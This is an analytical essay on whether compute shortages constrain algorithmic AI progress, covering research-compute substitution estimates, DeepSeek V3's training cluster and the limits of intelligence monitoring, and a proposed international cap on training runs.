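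The test has two versions. In the first, research effort depends on the amount of research compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. In the second, it depends on how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run the company has enough compute to run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. If a company doubles both its research compute and the size of its training runs, it can run no more of these experiments than before. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

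The two versions give different results because a unit of compute became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute when its price fell, as they would if it could replace labour. They also spent a growing share on frontier-sized experiments even though these became more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them.

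Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and a weakness in their data makes it hard to choose. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, the same quantity therefore appears on both sides of the equation, up to a constant, and cancels out. The estimate depends only on how headcount moved with wages, compute prices and the size of training runs, and contains no independent information about experiments. They acknowledge this version "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

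The ratio can be far from a third. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that everything outside the final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if it were the same factor every year, but a change in the ratio between 2014 and 2024 would. Whitfill also accepts that σ itself might change, because researchers might be able to make up for scarce compute at first but not later.

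### Can small trials replace large ones?

Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 review of post-training gains, argues that the second version exaggerates the need for large experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he suggests that researchers can extrapolate from trials that use smaller and smaller fractions of a company's compute. He also notes that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving room for fewer and fewer experiments near frontier size. If progress depended on those experiments, he argues, it should have slowed, and it did not.

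The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect are broadly consistent with his premise. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, while the stock of AI chips has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized training runs the world's AI chips could support falls by roughly a sixth to a third each year.

But algorithmic discoveries depend more on how many chips the leading AI companies have than on the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, and each dollar buys more compute every year. Anthropic, at least, may be able to run about as many frontier-sized experiments as before. Davidson's other premise, that progress did not slow, is hard to check because published estimates of the pace of progress range from almost nothing to 60-fold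 a year.

Davidson's second argument does not depend on this history. He notes that estimates of σ for other industries imply that unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers with today's chips could speed up AI progress by at most a factor of between 2 and 100. An estimate for American manufacturing implies a ceiling of about 6. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, because researchers have options that factory managers lack. They can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, choose better ideas and improve every part of the software. He adds that developers would take whichever route to better AI was least constrained by compute, so only one route has to avoid large experiments. In a survey he mentions, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be 6 times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. These guesses suggest that people in the field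 think talent matters a great deal even when the number of chips stays the same.

Josephson, in his essay for Epoch AI, accepts that researchers learn from experiments below frontier size but thinks Davidson overlooks how large a "small" experiment now is. One at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is tiny compared with GPT-4's training run but far more than companies used a few years ago or independent researchers can use now. Josephson thinks experiments of this size are enough to identify methods whose gains depend on scale. Companies with a lot of compute would then keep a research advantage without constantly running frontier-sized experiments.

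He is probably right about the advantage. A hundred H100s running for a week at the realistic speed used earlier perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 15 times the compute used to train GPT-2. Few university groups could run many trials of that size. But he also concedes a good deal about hidden breakthroughs, because if a few hundred chips are enough to identify the best methods, a government or a medium-sized company could do the same. MiniMax's experiment budget would pay for about 60 such trials at a time, all year.

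### Does AI-run research need less compute?

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did no research before 2025. Coding agents, which are programs built on language models that write and run code with little supervision, now do some. They could reduce the compute that research needs by running fewer bad experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic ran its own comparison of its models with human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. A 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, made the better decision 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the 2025 models.

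Running agents also takes a fast-growing amount of compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

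Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improved models would have to speed up research for progress to keep accelerating without additional people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their assumptions, each additional point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. They then compare two sets of Anthropic models that are 16 points apart. Anthropic's staff reported that the newer models made them about 4 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high. They conclude that improved models do not yet speed up research enough, though the effect appears to be growing.

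If Cunningham and colleagues' model is roughly right, AI research could sustain its own acceleration only once the compute for running AI researchers had become one of its largest costs. Their formulas treat AI labour as the compute used to run models, multiplied by a factor for the models' quality. Older estimates imply that one more index point raises this factor by about 15 to 30 percent. Total research effort rises by less, because the gain is multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running models. To reach the 15 percent threshold, that share would have to be about half at the higher estimate and the entire budget at the lower one. Cunningham and colleagues think the real share is still low.

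Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new network architectures. This could limit the overall effect. If two necessary processes each use half the compute, speeding up one without limit can at most double the efficiency of the whole. Developers would still need large experiments for the part that agents cannot check easily.

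*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour in research, but explicitly leaves out whether a shortage of compute for experiments could stop the process.

Agents will most likely reduce the compute needed for each discovery while raising total research compute. Prime Intellect's 10,000 contest experiments, for example, needed little compute apart from whatever the agents themselves used. A state with few experts could use chips to run agents that do research work. A secret project could then recruit fewer people, but it would have to find chips for the agents as well as the experiments.

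### What a follower can skip

A leading company runs most of its experiments to find out what works, and a follower that already has the answers can skip them. Followers can get answers from published papers, from distillation and from knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu also mention rumours and studying a model's behaviour to reconstruct how its developer built it. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, adds that researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. He gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

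In theory, a follower that skipped every experiment would pay only for the final run, about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. But two followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent roughly four fifths or more of their R&D compute on things other than final runs. MiniMax's share for final runs looks somewhat higher than OpenAI's, as one would expect from a follower, but Z.ai's does not. Three companies with such wide margins of error are too little evidence to show whether followers generally spend a larger share on final runs. Ho takes the two companies' continued spending on experiments as evidence that copying does not remove the need for experiments.

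The companies differ much more in absolute spending than in these shares. Outside its final training runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, roughly 24 times as much as Z.ai (about $189 million) and 40 times as much as MiniMax (about $109 million). These ratios do not measure how much copying saves, because the two smaller companies' models were less capable than OpenAI's and the periods do not match exactly. But both companies could build serious models with a few percent of OpenAI's spending on experiments, partly because others had already paid to find out what works.

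A rival that wants to develop its own secret method can't copy that step from anyone, but it can take almost everything else from published work and reserve its own experiments for the few ideas that the leaders have missed. It could put a budget like MiniMax's into one or two directions, whereas OpenAI has to pursue many at once to stay ahead.

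## What monitoring could see: DeepSeek's cluster and a proposed cap on training

DeepSeek was close to being the kind of rival that spends a modest budget on a few good ideas. The release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 surprised American officials and AI developers, even though DeepSeek had already published many of its methods, the number of chips it used and the length of its main training run.

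### What DeepSeek had published by the end of 2024

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Its report on DeepSeek-V2 had already described the two designs at the core of DeepSeek-V3: a mixture-of-experts layout with many small experts, and a type of self-attention that compresses what the model must keep in memory while it generates text. DeepSeek's engineers had also written about Fire-Flyer, a low-cost computing system that *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) presents as an earlier product of the same approach.

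In December 2024 the company published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gives an unusually exact account of a large training run:

| Stage | Chip-hours on H800s |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

The cluster had 2,048 chips, so the whole run would have taken 57 days without interruptions. At the assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it cost $5.576 million.

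Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, a better chip, and performed about as well or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used, and DeepSeek's cluster would have needed more than 20 months to supply them.

Part of the saving came from doing less arithmetic, because V3's mixture-of-experts design uses only a small part of the model for each token. The rest came from getting more out of each chip. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than longer ones, and it claims to be the first to show that this works in an extremely large model. Its software also moved data between chips while they were calculating, so they spent little time waiting for one another.

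Some commentators doubted the figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training cost to V3's design and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10 percent below what DeepSeek reported. This check relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model, so it shows only that the reported figures are consistent with that description.

DeepSeek also wrote in the V3 report that it had used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. A careful reader could therefore have learned, weeks before R1's release, that the company had a working reasoning model.

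In 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, not money. The remark was a sign that DeepSeek had a strong reason to get more out of the chips it had, though an analyst could also have taken it as a sign of weakness.

### Who was surprised

Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, said her team briefed senior American officials before OpenAI released its first reasoning model (The Washington Times, 2025). The team told them, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it believed the company was four to six months ahead. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected the first company to reproduce its reasoning breakthrough to be Chinese.

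So OpenAI's forecast of its lead was about right, but it was wrong about who would close the gap. Counting chips would have encouraged that mistake. DeepSeek notes in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta had built clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations also said they were surprised, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article infers that American intelligence agencies had done some early research but had not warned policymakers what DeepSeek's work meant. This inference is hard to check because most of the agencies' work is secret. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

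The article lists public signs that analysts could have followed up:

- Chinese media had published detailed profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, covering its ambition to build human-level AI and its new office of 1,950 square metres.
- SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about its capabilities several times.
- Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards the cost of compute.

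These signs would have put DeepSeek on a list of companies worth following. But many companies rent offices and receive subsidies without ever building a leading model, so the signs were weak evidence of how good DeepSeek's methods were. Its technical papers were much better evidence, and reading them required expertise but no spying. The Cipher Brief's most relevant proposal is to let intelligence analysts talk more freely to American companies, because analysts must currently go through onerous bureaucratic procedures first.

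Outsiders could also misjudge DeepSeek's spending from its own figures, because the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments. In Denain and Wu's estimates for three other developers, final runs accounted for 10 to 23 percent of spending on research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent between $24 million and $56 million on research compute over the period, or more if it also trained other models for release.

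### A cluster of about three megawatts

OpenAI has disclosed its total computing capacity in units of electrical power, which provides a starting point for a rough estimate of the cluster's power draw. Dividing these figures by Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute gives about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023, 1.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.1 at the end of 2025. The number falls as newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

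If an H800 counts as one H100 and DeepSeek's data centre was about as efficient as OpenAI's in one of those years, 2,048 chips drew between 2 and 4 megawatts. Adding up the power used by the hardware gives a similar figure. An H800 draws up to about 700 watts, and if the rest of the server, the network and the cooling together use as much again, the total is up to about 2.9 megawatts.

The three megawatts estimated for DeepSeek's cluster would supply about 2,400 average American homes. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts Colossus 2, an xAI site and the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly 300 times as much. Colossus 2 is newer, but the gap was already large when DeepSeek trained V3. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's total capacity was about 600 megawatts, 200 times the estimate for DeepSeek's cluster.

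### What outsiders can measure

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, recommend that American intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they are using it. They suggest using satellite images, infrared sensors, human sources, intercepted communications and records of the chip supply chain, and compare the task to tracking nuclear material. Satellites can show a large building under construction and infrared sensors can show the heat it gives off, so these methods suit a site like Colossus 2. A three-megawatt cluster, however, could occupy part of an ordinary commercial data centre, where its heat would be hard to tell apart from that of other computers.

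Sales records can reveal smaller clusters, because a seller knows how many chips it shipped and to whom. Scher and Thiergart also favour tracking chips because better distributed training methods could let many data centres train one model together, which would make the size of any single site less informative.

But the buyer may not be the user. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace, Barnett notes, because a lack of formal records can hide them from financial and supply-chain investigations.

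Power data can show what kind of work a cluster is doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step, which causes large, coordinated peaks in power use. Answering users' questions tends to use less power, and more evenly. Fist and colleagues report early evidence that distinguishing the two may be trivial if the operator isn't trying to disguise the work, but they treat deliberate disguise as an open question. Scher and Thiergart expect distinguishing them to be difficult against a well-resourced state. Detailed readings also require a meter at the site, so they suit an agreed inspection better than spying.

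Company disclosures are useful but imprecise. Epoch AI combined them with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres to estimate the compute of five American developers. Of the five, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its power capacity over time. Even for OpenAI, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The width of that interval is about 450 times the size of DeepSeek's V3 cluster.

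An analyst who had overcome these difficulties would have known that DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips for 57 days to train one model. If the analyst assumed that DeepSeek used chips as efficiently as Meta did, the run would have looked an eleventh the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B. The analyst could have corrected that error only by learning about DeepSeek's methods or testing the finished model.

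Anyone could do both once DeepSeek had published its papers and model. To do the same with a secretive developer, an intelligence service would need sources inside the company. Fist and colleagues also recommend that agencies collect intelligence on Chinese research leads, executives and laboratory computer systems.

### Is a rival's AI work too hard to observe?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments may be unable to monitor one another's AI work well enough to base a strategy on it. It criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. Under this proposal, the United States and China would each deter the other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its projects. The threat works only if each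 country can tell when the other is getting close to dominance.

The article gives four reasons for doubt. Chips, compute and data centres are unreliable guides to progress because algorithms, model designs and efficient use of data may matter as much. The article's main example of this is DeepSeek. A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to keep up. The work is spread across many companies and sites. Finally, each country may suspect that the other's spies want to steal its methods as well as monitor it.

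Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be dangerous. One country might see the other stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new model design. The article relies on The Cipher Brief for its account of officials' surprise over DeepSeek, so the two are not independent evidence of an intelligence failure.

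The best reply is that large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and private researchers can already map many of them. In June 2025, the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project published a report listing the addresses, operating status, computing capacity and main backers of 207 Chinese AI data centres. According to The Washington Times, the report included one about 30 yards under the sea off Hainan, which ran assistants based on DeepSeek's models.

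This reply works well for the largest runs. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI would need at least 200,000 H100s for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At 1.1 to 1.6 kilowatts each, the chips would draw 220 to 320 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. Observers would probably get some warning of a secret project that had to train at that scale, though they might not learn what made its model good.

The reply works less well for a project the size of V3. Barnett himself says that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world total, because a small share could still be enough for a dangerous training run. He adds that smaller countries' stocks of AI chips are growing rapidly. How much monitoring is enough therefore depends on the size of the smallest run that could produce a dangerous model, which a legal limit on training also has to identify.

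### A draft agreement to cap training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, and Barnett is a co-author. They want governments to stop AI development before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and to keep the ban in place until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would independently verify the other's compliance.

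The draft treats training runs according to their size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it prohibits them.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

Anyone who owns more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Companies could still use existing AI models, so monitored data centres would keep serving customers.

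The cap is low by recent standards. V3's pretraining run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times the cap, and Scher and colleagues note that R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B were only slightly above it. At 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could reach the cap in 11 days. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would need four years to reach it, but only two weeks to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP. The 16-chip rule therefore does much more to prevent runs above the cap than to make developers seek approval for runs between the two limits.

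DeepSeek's cluster was 128 times the 16-chip limit, so it would have had to be in a monitored facility. The draft lets inspectors check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. If inspectors could see enough of the training software, they would learn about an algorithm before its results appeared. Outside observers had no such access to DeepSeek, and none has it to a rival's AI projects today.

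The proposal also has no political support, and secret state projects might evade it, as Scher and colleagues admit. Because countries would keep their chips, a country could openly break the agreement and start a large training run, leaving others little time to respond.

The technology to verify compliance without intrusive inspections isn't ready either. Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people in the world work on it. They recommend preparing verification measures through the existing dialogue between the United States and China.

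### How long would the cap hold?

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. It stays out of legal reach until better methods cut that requirement a hundredfold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes

*t* = ln(100)/ln(*r*) years

Falling below the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP means a reduction of 10,000 times, which takes exactly twice as long.

| Yearly fall in compute | Source of the rate | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²² FLOP |
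|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times | MIRI, catching up with known capabilities, 2023–2025 | 13 months | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 6.2 years | 12.4 years |
| 1.57 times | The experiment with seven recipes and seven corpora, 2019–2025 | 10.2 years | 20.4 years |

The model would not stay above the cap for decades at any of these rates. For it to stay above an unchanged cap for 20 years, compute requirements would have to fall by less than a factor of 1.26 a year.

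R1 shows how quickly a fixed limit can become outdated. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, so a fourfold reduction in the compute needed would bring a model of its ability below the cap. If that compute falls by a factor of 3 a year, this would already have happened by about April 2026. If it falls by a factor of 2.1, it would happen around November 2026. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

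The arithmetic treats each rate as constant, and none of the four is exactly the rate needed to assess the cap. MIRI's rate of 60 is the least suitable for a model that nobody has built, because it measures how quickly developers catch up with existing models, which is easier than going beyond them. Under the draft agreement, existing models would stay in use, so developers might continue to catch up rapidly on capabilities those models already have.

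The rates of 3 and 2.1 come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. The rate of 1.57 comes from comparisons at a fixed amount of compute, which is closer to conditions under a cap, but those runs were 100,000 times smaller than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of that gain came from better data, and data filtering may help less in larger runs.

Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind the existing estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten, so the cap could last much longer or shorter than the table shows.

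### Would a cap still need limits on research?

Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for it. One is that if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, smaller and smaller clusters would become dangerous, until governments had to monitor consumer computers.

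Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could undermine the agreement with little warning. Third, an approach other than deep learning, which trains the large neural networks behind today's systems, might need far less compute.

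Forethought uses scale dependence to challenge the first reason. If most past gains came from methods that worked better as training runs grew, a cap would hold back many future gains too, since nobody could legally train at the sizes where those methods work best. Compute requirements would then fall more slowly under a cap than the rate of 3 times a year implies. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would be more effective than earlier estimates suggested and that governments would have less need to ban and monitor research.

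Suppose a new method has a gain of 2 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the gain grows as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by 2.4, so it is about 12 at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer who obeys the cap gets a gain of only 2. If most future discoveries behave like this, the cap will hold back most of their benefit, even without limits on research.

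The effect could be large. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of only 2.6 between 2012 and 2023 to improvements that work equally well at any scale, or about 1.09 times a year. If methods kept improving only at that rate, the compute needed to train the dangerous model would take more than 50 years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is probably too optimistic. The factor of 2.6 leaves out most of the gains from better data and all the gains from post-training. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is also large enough to benefit from many scale-dependent methods, which can bring large gains even below the cap. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already several thousandfold at 10²² FLOP. The answer depends on how much future methods gain below the cap, which cannot be determined from past methods.

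Forethought also acknowledges that its reasoning relies partly on the unproven assumption that gains from post-training grow with scale too. It says some of its inferences become less likely if that assumption is wrong.

Forethought's reasoning also raises a concern about violations of the cap. Researchers could keep inventing methods that give small gains in legal runs and much larger gains in bigger ones. A country that abandoned the agreement might then get several of these larger gains at once. Scale dependence would make the cap last longer, but it could also increase the reward for breaking it.

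Forethought draws the opposite lesson for plans that let compute grow. It cites the proposal *AI 2040*, which would raise the size of the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Larger runs would make scale-dependent methods more valuable and easier to notice, so restrictions on research would be less likely to stop people from finding them. If Forethought is right, a government that can limit either compute or algorithmic research, but not both, should limit compute.

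Barnett still argues in his 2026 paper that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A period that short is plausible only in some cases. If compute requirements fall by a factor of 3 a year, they fall by a factor of 1.7 in six months, which matters only if a dangerous model is already close to the cap. If they fall by a factor of 60 a year, the six-month factor is almost 8.

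His more persuasive argument is about the consequences of being wrong. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. A top open model's parameters take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a country that has trained a dangerous model cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.

Governments would also have no reliable sign that algorithmic progress was about to defeat the cap. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, while a government that discovers tampering with its chip monitoring could still repair the system. A government that accepted Forethought's estimate and turned out to be wrong might therefore be unable to correct its mistake.

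This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed cap for decades, but it does not show that governments could enforce a ban on research. Scher and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower protection, and they think probably thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do such research. Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to uncooperative countries and that governments might not open classified programmes to inspectors. Tracking human researchers would also be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

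He recommends several steps that governments could take before deciding whether to restrict research. One is to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing time from large data centres instead. A company like DeepSeek could then still do its experiments and train its models, but on chips whose location and owner governments already knew.
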